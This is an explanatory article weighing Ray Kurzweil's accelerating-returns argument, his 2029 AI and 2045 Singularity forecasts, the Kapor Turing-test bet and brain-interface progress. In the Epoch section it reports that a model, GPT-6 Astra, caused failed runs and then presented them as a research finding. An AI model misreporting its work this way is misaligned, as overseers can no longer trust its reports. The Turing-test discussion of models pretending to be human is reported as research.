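# Ray Kurzweil on accelerating returns, human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity

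## Who is Ray Kurzweil, and does his law of accelerating returns hold?

Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, is an American inventor and futurist. BenBella Books, which will publish his memoir *My Exponential Life* in July 2027, credits him with the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind and the first synthesizer that could recreate a grand piano. According to Speakers Associates' *Ray Kurzweil*, he left Google in 2025 after 13 years, but *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) still called him a Google researcher. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he dated the Singularity to 2045, when he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence by merging with AI. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

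The term "singularity" and the ideas behind it predate Kurzweil. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised "singularity" in the 1980s and 1990s as a name for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.

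### How the law works

Both of Kurzweil's dates rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that an evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the methods that one stage produced to build the next, so each stage arrives sooner than the last. For instance, engineers use existing computers to design new ones. He adds that as computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, and the rate of exponential growth itself rises exponentially. He calls this double exponential growth.

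Kurzweil recognises that a paradigm, meaning one technical approach to a problem, follows an S-curve. Growth is slow at first, then fast, then levels off as the approach nears its limits. He claims that a new paradigm takes over at about that point, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. Critics compare such trends to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until food and space ran out. Kurzweil replies that technology draws on its own growing stock of tools and on human ingenuity in changing markets, resources he regards as relatively unbounded. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit on computing, but does not expect anyone to come near it this century.

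His main evidence is the price-performance of computing, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum buys after adjusting for inflation. He plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that price-performance grew through five paradigms: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, then machines built from relays, then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, then integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these.

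Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end "no later than the year 2019", when transistor features would be a few atoms wide. He thought the obvious successor was circuits built in three dimensions, like the brain, perhaps out of carbon nanotubes. He was roughly right about the direction, but there was no clean switch from one technology to the other. Chipmakers went on fitting more transistors onto their chips after 2019, though more slowly and at rising cost. Memory makers now stack cells in hundreds of layers, and processor makers build transistors as raised fins or stacked sheets and join several chips in one package. But a processor's logic still sits mostly in a single layer of transistors, made of silicon rather than nanotubes. Much of the recent gain has come from chips specialised for neural networks, which do less precise arithmetic but far more of it at once.

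Kurzweil applies the law to far more than computing. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. That is a little high, since a rate that doubles smoothly every ten years yields about 15,000 years' worth in a century. The total reaches 20,000 if each decade is counted at its closing rate, or if the doubling itself speeds up, as he also believes. A larger problem is that nobody has a unit for "progress" in general. Calculations per second per dollar can be measured, so the case for the law has to rest mostly on the computing data.

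### The equations

In a sidebar to the essay, Kurzweil expresses the argument as a simple model. V is the computing power that a fixed cost buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = C1·W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power, dW/dt = C2·V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W0·e^(C1·C2·t), where W0 is the knowledge at the start, and V grows at the same exponential rate.

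He then brings in spending, N, and lets that grow exponentially too. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to the total amount of computing, N·V, which gives dW/dt = C1·C2·N·W. If N = N0·e^(g·t), the solution is:

W = W0·exp[(C1·C2·N0/g)·(e^(g·t) − 1)]

This formula is a true double exponential, because its exponent itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil printed a different one, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), which reduces to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²) because raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents. With t squared in the exponent, growth still accelerates, but the percentage growth rate rises linearly instead of exponentially. The error matters little, since his starting equations do imply the double exponential he wanted. Neither formula reaches infinity at any finite date. Kurzweil acknowledges this, and describes the Singularity as growth too fast for unenhanced people to follow,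 not as a mathematical rupture.

Kurzweil's conclusion depends more on his assumptions than on his algebra. His equations have no term for paradigms, so they don't explain why a new one should arrive on time. He relies on the four past handovers for that. The equations also leave out diminishing returns. Suppose each advance is harder than the one before, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to N·W^p, with p between zero and one. If spending is constant, knowledge then grows polynomially rather than exponentially. If spending grows exponentially at rate g, the growth of knowledge settles into an ordinary exponential with rate g/(1 − p). This is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal multiples.

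### The curve against his own later figures

Kurzweil also fitted a curve to the twentieth-century machines, and this one is a genuine double exponential:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6·3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve gives a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second per $1,000 for 1900, about 2.5 billion for 2000, and about 2.3×10^16 for 2024. In la Repubblica's 2024 interview *Today everyone talks about AI*, Kurzweil put Nvidia's B200 chip at 500 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 5×10^14 for $1,000. That is about 1/46 of the curve's value for 2024, and the curve had reached that level around 2019.

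Two things make the comparison inexact. First, if the essay's constant dollars are dollars of about 2000, inflation accounts for a factor of a little under two. Second, Kurzweil noted in 2001 that his values from 2000 onward assume neural-net calculations, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, and that difference could account for the whole gap. Nvidia designed the B200 for neural networks, though, so its figure presumably includes much of that saving already. The shortfall is probably real, but its size is unknown.

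The doubling times are better evidence than a single point. In 2001 Kurzweil's whole case for double exponential growth was that doubling times were shrinking, and he reported that the 49 machines did not fall on a straight line even on a logarithmic chart. By June 2024, in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he described "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". He explains the chart the same way in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 transcript*. A straight line means a constant doubling time, which is a different and weaker claim. He did not mention the change to Science Friday or la Repubblica.

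His newer numbers fit the weaker claim. He says a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 500 billion in 2024, which is a rise of about 71 quadrillion-fold, or 56 doublings in 85 years. (The la Repubblica interview gives the rise as 75 trillion-fold, which is a thousand times too small. He told Science Friday it was 75 quadrillion-fold, but the endpoint he gave there, 135 billion, would make it 19 quadrillion-fold.) Porsche quotes his calculation that a dollar buys roughly 11,200 times more computing power than when his 2005 book came out. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in the 19 years to 2024. Doubling every year would have produced a rise of about half a million-fold.

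| Period | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | 3 years | Kurzweil's 2001 essay |
| 1950–1966 | 2 years | Kurzweil's 2001 essay |
| Around 2001 | 1 year | Kurzweil's 2001 essay |
| 2024 | 11 months | The curve he fitted in 2001, extended |
| 2005–2024 | 17 months | His 11,200-fold rise |
| 1939–2024 | 18 months | His endpoints for 1939 and 2024 |

Annual doubling did not last because it depended on rising clock speeds. In 2001 Kurzweil was multiplying two trends, with chips having twice as many transistors every two years and each transistor running twice as fast. Clock speeds stopped climbing in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, and designers had to look for gains in parallel processing and specialised hardware.

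Béla Nagy and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology*, examined six historical series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they could reject plain exponential growth but not growth with shrinking doubling times. This independent evidence supports the younger Kurzweil's claim of faster-than-exponential growth, at least for the period the data cover. The series end too early to show much of what followed the stall in clock speeds.

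For the later period, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 (*Trends in GPU price-performance*, 2022). They found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, and about every 2.1 years for the models that machine-learning researchers typically use. Both doubling times are longer than Kurzweil's 17 or 18 months, partly because a comparison at fixed numerical precision leaves out the gain from switching to lower-precision numbers.

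Spending has grown much as Kurzweil's model requires. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the total stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. If price-performance doubles only every 18 months or so, more than half of that growth must come from people buying more chips. Yet despite this spending, price-performance shows no clear upward bend. Kurzweil's model predicts this result if each advance is harder than the last, although a few years of data are not enough to confirm it.

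### The complexity brake

The best-known reply to Kurzweil also centers on diminishing returns. In "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 *MIT Technology Review* article, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that his law is an extrapolation that can stop holding, not a law of nature. Their main objection concerned software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and developing that software requires understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building an equivalent from scratch. Science would have to accelerate massively to reach a detailed understanding of the brain by 2045.

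Allen and Greaves expected progress in understanding natural systems to slow down, because of what they called the "complexity brake". The further scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He answered the charge that his law is not a law by comparing technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He also disputed the complexity brake, arguing that the design of the brain cannot contain more information than the genome does. He put the compressed genome at about 50 million bytes, roughly half of them concerned with the brain, and argued that the brain's apparent complexity is mostly repetition of a few patterns.

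The gas analogy assumes what is in dispute, since physicists have a theory that explains why the molecules average out, while Kurzweil has mainly the past record. The genome argument is more interesting but proves less than he needs. It limits the length of the instructions for building a brain but not the work of finding out what they produce, because a short program can generate behaviour that takes decades to understand.

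AI developers largely avoided this dispute. They built large language models by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without a detailed theory of the brain or a copy of one. That weakens the complexity brake as an argument about AI, though not necessarily as an argument about neuroscience. Kurzweil only partly predicted this approach. In 2001 he called reverse-engineering the brain "the most compelling scenario", but he also described training massively parallel neural nets and having computers read all of the world's literature.

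### Are the milestones hand-picked?

Critics have also questioned Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration outside computing. In *The Singularity Is Near* he plotted major events in evolution and technology, from the first cells to the personal computer, with the time before the present on one axis and the time to the next event on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line. The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had chosen many of the early events arbitrarily. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, objected that because the axes measure time back from the present, someone drawing the same chart in any other century would also have found acceleration heading toward their own time.

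Kurzweil defends himself by pointing out that he plotted fifteen lists of key events from different sources, including reference works, and found the same trend in each. This addresses the suspicion that he picked events to suit himself, but not Kelly's objection. Everyone who draws up such a list remembers the recent past in more detail than the remote past, so fifteen lists will share that bias and agree with one another. The computing data are more reliable because a machine's speed and price do not depend on who is looking back at them, though here too Kurzweil chose which 49 machines to plot.

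### Does cheaper computing speed up everything else?

In *Singularity draft review*, the economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2005), took the computing trend seriously but questioned what follows from it. He observed that technical change outside computers and communications had become very slow. Americans, for example, spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier and often travelled more slowly. In his analysis, whether cheap computing could change that depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent.

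If the elasticity is above one, people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper. Its share of the economy rises, and more and more industries start to improve at the pace of computers. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990 as the industry went digital. If the elasticity is below one, computing becomes almost free, its share shrinks towards nothing, and the rest of the economy carries on as before. Growth stays near its customary 3 percent only if the elasticity is very close to one, which is why Quiggin speaks of a knife-edge. At the time, he thought it was slightly above one. He also suggested that it might stay close to one because, in problems such as weather forecasting, each equal step of improvement takes a multiple of the computing power the last one took.

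In October 2026 Quiggin reposted the review as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). The subtitle describes superhuman AI as "20 years away", like fusion power, but neither the new introduction nor the old review gives an argument for that number. The economic point has held up better. A month later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he applied it to the AI boom. If superintelligent agents arrive, AI could grow fast enough to take over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform coding and mathematics, leave many other fields largely unchanged, and lose investors most of the money they have put into data centres. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible" but said no one can tell for sure.

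Growth statistics so far count against Kurzweil. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recovers a passage of his 2001 essay that he left out of later reprints. In it, he argued that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the rebound from the pandemic. Quarterly rates in 2025 were mostly above it, but that is too short a period to be strong evidence.

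Kurzweil argues in the 2024 book that the statistics miss most of the gain. The IBM computer he used as a student added $3.1 million to economic output when MIT bought it in 1963, while a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times more powerful adds a few hundred dollars. By valuing people's time, he estimated that Facebook alone gave American users $287 billion of benefit in 2020. His argument has some merit, since economists have long recognised that people can value a product at more than they pay for it. But FAI offers a more ordinary explanation for the missing growth, which is that each further tenfold increase in computing power may be worth less to the people who buy it. And if Kurzweil is right that the statistics miss the benefits, the acceleration he expects could continue for years without producing the taxable income governments would need to pay their debts.

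## Why does he expect human-level AI by 2029, and how is the forecast faring?

Kurzweil reached 2029 by estimating when computers would match the brain's raw processing power, then allowing some years for the software. In 2001, he estimated that power at 2×10^16 calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons, about 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations per second per connection. He projected from his price-performance curve that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023.

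He called the estimate "conservatively high" and argued that an error of several orders of magnitude would shift the date by relatively few years. That follows from exponential growth, but the size of the shift depends on the doubling time. A thousandfold error takes ten doublings to make up, which is ten years at the annual doubling he assumed and 15 years at the 18-month doubling in the long-run record.

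He has since lowered the estimate, to a range of 10^14 to 10^16 in *The Singularity Is Near* and to 10^14 in *The Singularity Is Nearer*. *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026), the Croatian reprint of a *Popular Mechanics* article, gives a far lower number. It says Kurzweil argued in 1999 that AGI would come with machines capable of a trillion operations per second (10^12), which he expected in 2029. A trillion can't have been the original threshold, because in his 1999 book he expected an ordinary $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2009, and the fastest supercomputers had already passed it.

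In 2024, $1,000 bought 5×10^14 calculations per second at the price-performance he credits to Nvidia's B200 chip. That is five times the brain estimate in his latest book but a fortieth of his 2001 estimate, which $1,000 would not buy until about 2032 if price-performance doubles every 18 months. But AI developers never had to wait until $1,000 bought that much computing, because they can spread the cost of a data centre over millions of users. His estimates also cover only running a mind. Training one takes far more computing, and he had no separate figure for that.

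The second step, software, was always the weaker one. Kurzweil argued his side of a wager in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), where he expected engineers to copy the brain's methods. By his count, scientists had reverse-engineered two dozen of its several hundred regions, and he expected them to send scanners the size of blood cells through its capillaries within 20 to 25 years. He concluded that people would understand how the brain works "well within thirty years". This is a judgement about the pace of neuroscience, and it fits 2026 or 2031 about as well as 2029.

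The blood-cell-sized scanners have not arrived, and developers built large language models without them. Kurzweil also thought an AI would master basic language before reading all of human literature, whereas language models learned language by reading. So if human-level AI does arrive by 2029, he will have been right about the date and the importance of cheap computing, but largely wrong about where the software would come from. And since these models are not copies of the brain, the brain's capacity is a poor guide to how much computing they need.

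### What he means by human-level

In 2002 Kurzweil's criterion for human-level AI was the Turing test. He argued that no set of tricks would let a machine pass a properly designed test without intelligence "at a fully human level", because the judge can raise any subject, probe it and switch to another.

By 2024 he was using the term AGI and had raised his standard. He told the *Guardian* that AGI means AI that can do everything any human can do, but better. He allowed that the best people might still lead in a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays, for a few years after 2029. In January 2026, on Peter Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots*, he described AGI as expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights across them. He expected the argument over whether it had arrived to last another three or four years and end in 2029.

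A system could meet one of these standards without meeting another. A chatbot could pass for an ordinary person without being expert in anything, while a system with expert knowledge of thousands of fields might still be unable to load a dishwasher. In June 2026 Kurzweil acknowledged that AI still lacked an understanding of physics and the ability to do household work as a robot, and said he expected it to have both by about 2029.

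### How close are the systems of late 2026?

By "physics" he presumably meant everyday physics, such as what happens when a robot grips a wet glass. In theoretical physics, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has already solved two open problems, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The business professor Ethan Mollick tried the same model and called it "almost" AGI. But *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) asks whether AI is as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. It leaves out the physical world and dealings with other people, which Kurzweil's 2024 definition includes.

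Models look less capable in tests on real work. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work and scored them against what it expects of an employee, so a model can take over a task only if it scores 100 percent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65 percent in October 2026. They did better at well-defined jobs such as coding than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models under study.

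A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on the exercise, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. The models fell short on the everyday work of one research group, while Kurzweil's January definition requires expertise in thousands of fields.

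Kurzweil's forecast looks better when judged by AI's rate of improvement than by its current ability. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the best success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026. Developers have released stronger models since. Three more years of progress at roughly that pace would bring AI close to his standard on computer-based work. Progress in household robots is harder to judge from these results because the projects involve no physical work.

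### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Because of a bet made in 2002, someone other than Kurzweil will judge his forecast. Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group Kapor co-founded, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

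Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, senses and emotions, so a machine without them would have no experience to draw on when a shrewd judge asked about them. He thought reading would not help, because most knowledge of physical and emotional experience is tacit and has never been written down. He also pointed to the AI field's history of failed predictions, and doubted that a mind is only information processing.

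Kurzweil replied that a virtual body would be enough. He said emotion is the most complex thing the brain handles, but engineers can reproduce it because it is still something the brain does. He added that the test requires only convincing reactions to feelings, and that whether the machine has feelings is a separate question.

Language models have done much to refute Kapor on tacit knowledge, because people have written much more about their inner lives than he supposed. He may still be right in some cases. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

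Kurzweil (2002) set out the procedure in *A wager on the Turing test*, in consultation with Kapor. A committee of three (one member for each side and a third whom those two choose) appoints three judges and three human foils, people who compete with the computer to seem human. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a trial. Candidates may invent their life histories. The computer must then meet two conditions:

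- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median of at least two of the three foils.

A computer can fool two judges and still lose. Suppose the second and third judges decide that it is human, but the three of them rank the candidates like this:

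| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The computer's median of 2 equals foil C's but is lower than A's and B's, so it matched only one foil when it needed to match two.

Even a perfect imitator would often fail the ranking condition. If the judges could do no better than rank the four at random, the computer would have a median rank of 3 or 4 half the time, which always meets the condition. It would pass with a median rank of 2 in another sixteenth of cases, so its overall chance would be 9 in 16, or about 56 percent.

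The number of trials the computer must pass is therefore important, but the general rules do not state it. A session has at least three trials. With three independent trials, the perfect imitator would have a 92 percent chance of meeting the ranking condition at least once, but only an 18 percent chance of meeting it all three times. The committee will have to settle the number when it writes the detailed procedures. It will also have to interpret the definition of a human judge or foil as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even externally, because a literal reading would exclude nearly everyone with a phone.

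### What actual Turing tests have found

Machines now pass much easier tests. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then pick the human. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56 percent of the time with the same kind of instruction. Without a persona, the rates fell to 36 and 38 percent. A 2026 version of the study extended some conversations to 15 minutes, and the models still passed as human, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

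A bot doesn't need much ability to pass a short test with casual judges. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises an earlier online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes and guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. When the partner was a bot, only 60 percent of guesses were right.

The Finnish test by Segersven and Henttonen comes closest to the bet in length. Its games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail because the internet holds relatively little colloquial Finnish. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, though, the result is also compatible with a moderate ability to tell the two apart. Despite their length, the games averaged only about five questions each, partly because every participant was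 answering someone else's questions at the same time.

| Test | Time | Judges | Machine's instructions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapor bet | 2 hours per candidate | 3, whom a committee picks | Seem as human as possible | No session yet |
| *Who are you?* on the online game | 2 minutes | Over 1.5 million players | Persona | 60% right against bots |
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | Two groups of participants | Humanlike persona | GPT-4.5 chosen 73% of the time |
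| Segersven and Henttonen | 30–100 minutes | 36 volunteers | Prompt the model wrote itself | 47% right, 44% wrong |

The Finnish judges' mistakes came mostly from their own methods. When they judged by language, such as slang or a missing comma, they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they asked about personal experience, and best when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. The bet's judges will each have eight hours to probe for such weaknesses, and Kapor's side has a say in who they are. I expect experienced judges to be much harder to fool than volunteers from a university database, though nobody has tested a current model against experienced judges for that long.

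### Why a very capable model might fail

Some of the obstacles have little to do with intelligence. A model may answer too quickly, write too well or know too much. Jones and Bergen found that knowing too much gave machines away. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), AI systems wrote messages more than three times as long as people's. The Finnish researchers avoided this problem by telling their model to match the length of the human's answer.

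Developers also train models to be honest about being machines, while the bet requires a machine to pretend to be human for hours. Jones called the test "a game about lying", as quoted in Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*. His co-author Bergen suggested that models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so. The Finnish result weakens Bergen's point, because ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own role prompt and passed with it.

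A commenter on the prediction market *AGI When?* argued that Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules because no one will ever train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the bet demands. That seems too strong, since whoever calls a session chooses the computer, and Kurzweil could have someone adapt an openly available model for the purpose. The rules can also be changed if they prove unfair or conflict with Turing's intent, so the two men could amend them if a machine fails only because it is too clever.

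Forecasters have favoured Kurzweil. On the site Metaculus, 525 people had put the chance of a pass at 85 percent by October 2025 (Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020). The smaller market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60 percent in July 2025. Both figures predate the Finnish test.

Neither man appears to have called a session or conceded. Kurzweil did not claim an early victory in 2014, when the chatbot Eugene Goostman, posing as a teenage boy, fooled a third of the judges at an event in London. He published a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims. Kurzweil or the committee can request a session at any time by paying for it, but the foundation need not hold more than two before the final one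 in 2029.

### His record as a forecaster

Kurzweil's supporters often credit him with 86 percent accuracy. The number comes from 2010, when he graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers through the forum LessWrong to grade the book's 2009 predictions independently. They rated somewhat under half of them true or weakly true, and about as many false or weakly false. Part of the difference probably comes from how much credit to give a technology that existed in 2009 but was not yet common. Other predictions were wrong, such as the one that people would by then create most text by speaking to a computer.

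In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the predictions about 2019, and the results were much worse. The volunteers judged more than half of them outright false and only about a quarter true or weakly true. For example, Kurzweil had expected household robots to be ubiquitous and reliable by 2019, and in June 2026 he was still waiting for them. The 2029 forecast comes from the same book and looks ten years further ahead, so his general record is a weak reason to trust it, and the results on AI itself are a better one.

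He deserves credit for expecting human-level AI earlier than most of his peers, though his favourite illustration of this is hard to verify. He says that after his 1999 prediction Stanford held a conference of several hundred AI experts, 80 percent of whom thought human-level AI would take 100 years. He probably means a symposium that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised there in April 2000, titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?". No published count of the participants' views seems to have survived. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, the typical respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2050. That is far sooner than 100 years, but at least a decade later than Kurzweil's date.

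## What does he mean by humans merging with AI?

Kurzweil puts the Singularity sixteen years after human-level AI because he thinks it requires people, not just machines, to become far more intelligent. He expects robots the size of blood cells to link the brain to artificial neurons in the cloud, which would do most of a person's thinking.

### The neocortex as a hierarchy of patterns

Kurzweil bases the plan on a theory about the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles language, perception and planning. He set out the theory in his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind* and summarised it for *Fortune* in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013). He claims the neocortex consists of about 300 million modules of roughly 100 neurons each, all running the same algorithm. Each module learns to recognise one pattern, and patterns at one level become building blocks for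 the next. When someone reads, for example, low-level modules recognise the strokes of a letter, those above them recognise letters, and higher ones recognise words.

There is some evidence for a common algorithm. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's group at MIT reported that when they rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that region developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, much as the visual cortex does. But cortical regions differ in their layers, cell types and wiring. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected in 2012 that hierarchical pattern recognition was an old idea and that Kurzweil had neglected most of what psychologists know about how people think. Kurzweil's 300 million modules of 100 neurons each would also require 30 billion neurons, nearly twice the usual estimate of about 16 billion for the human cortex.

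The theory matters to the merger because engineers could extend the neocortex by adding more of the same if all of it works alike. Kurzweil argues that the last big increase in neocortex made language, art and science possible, and he expects the next one to bring a comparable leap. But quantity can't be the whole explanation. In 2014, researchers counted 37 billion neurons in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, about twice the human number.

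### How the link would work

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil expects people to connect the upper levels of the neocortex to the cloud during the 2030s. Nanobots would enter the brain through its capillaries, without surgery, and relay signals wirelessly between biological and digital neurons. Someone with a hard problem could use a billion or ten billion extra pattern recognisers for a few seconds, roughly 3 to 33 times as many as the brain has naturally. The digital neurons would also be faster, because biological neurons run at several hundred cycles per second and computer chips at several billion. People could back up what they know and download new knowledge instead of studying it.

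Kurzweil's timetable has slipped a little. In 2013 he expected that by the late 2030s everyone would be using at least some conservative nanobot enhancements, for memory and the immune system. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, his 2024 summary of his new book, he expected nanobots to first enter the brain in the late 2030s.

### Why 2045?

Kurzweil uses "singularity" for the point when people have expanded their own minds so far that nobody today can picture the result. Vinge's definition would put it earlier, soon after 2029, when Kurzweil expects machines to overtake people. Kurzweil thinks people living through the change will cope because their own minds will be growing at the same time.

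He measures the mind's expansion by computing capacity, but his figures are inconsistent. In the 2024 book, the nonbiological part of the mind has thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when the link arrives, and many millions of times by 2045. In TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he likewise describes people as "a million times smarter" around 2045. But on the *Moonshots* podcast in January 2026, he defined the Singularity as a thousandfold gain. If capacity doubles every 16 months, as he says in the book, going from a thousandfold to a millionfold gain would take about 13 years.

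Kurzweil first arrived at 2045 by a different calculation, in *The Singularity Is Near*. He estimated the capacity of all human brains together at 10^26 calculations per second. He expected computers to match that in the early 2030s, but said this would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough to count as the Singularity. He projected that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second. He chose 2045 because a trillion dollars' worth of computers would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

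Computing is not on course for this. In 2024, $1,000 bought 5×10^14 calculations per second. If that amount doubles every 18 months, $1,000 will buy about 8×10^18 in 2045, which is 12 million times less than he projected. A millionfold expansion for one person still looks affordable, at about $12,000 in 2045 on his latest estimate of the brain's capacity, or $1.2 million at the top of his 2005 range.

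So the date now depends less on the price of computing than on the connection to the brain. It also depends on what the extra capacity would do for a person, and nobody has a scale on which one mind is a million times as intelligent as another.

### How far have brain-computer interfaces got?

Kurzweil acknowledged to la Repubblica that the devices made by Neuralink and Synchron, two American companies, were still in their infancy, and that Neuralink's did not have enough bandwidth. The numbers bear him out:

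| Device | Where it sits | Contacts with the brain | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink's N1 | Threads in the cortex | 1,024 electrodes | 21 trial participants by January 2026 |
| Synchron's Stentrode | A vein beside the motor cortex | 16 electrodes | 10 by late 2025 |
| UC Davis speech implant | Four small arrays in the cortex | 256 electrodes | 1 in the 2024 study |
| Kurzweil's nanobots | Capillaries of the brain | Billions of devices | None |

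These implants detect the movements a paralysed person is trying to make and turn them into cursor movements or speech. Neuralink's first user, Noland Arbaugh, reached about 8 bits per second with a cursor. The UC Davis team's patient, a man with the nerve disease ALS, talked with 97 percent accuracy at about 30 words a minute, compared with around 150 in ordinary conversation. Sending information into the brain is cruder. Cochlear implants, for example, which more than a million people have received, stimulate the auditory nerve through about two dozen electrodes.

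Connecting one electrode to each of Kurzweil's 300 million modules would take about 290,000 times as many electrodes as Neuralink's implant has, or about 18 doublings. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, 18 doublings would take well over a century. Neuralink hopes to go much faster, and in 2025 it announced plans for more than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028. Kurzweil's plan may also need far fewer electrodes if it connects only the top of the hierarchy. Still, he is relying on a new technology to replace electrodes within about a decade.

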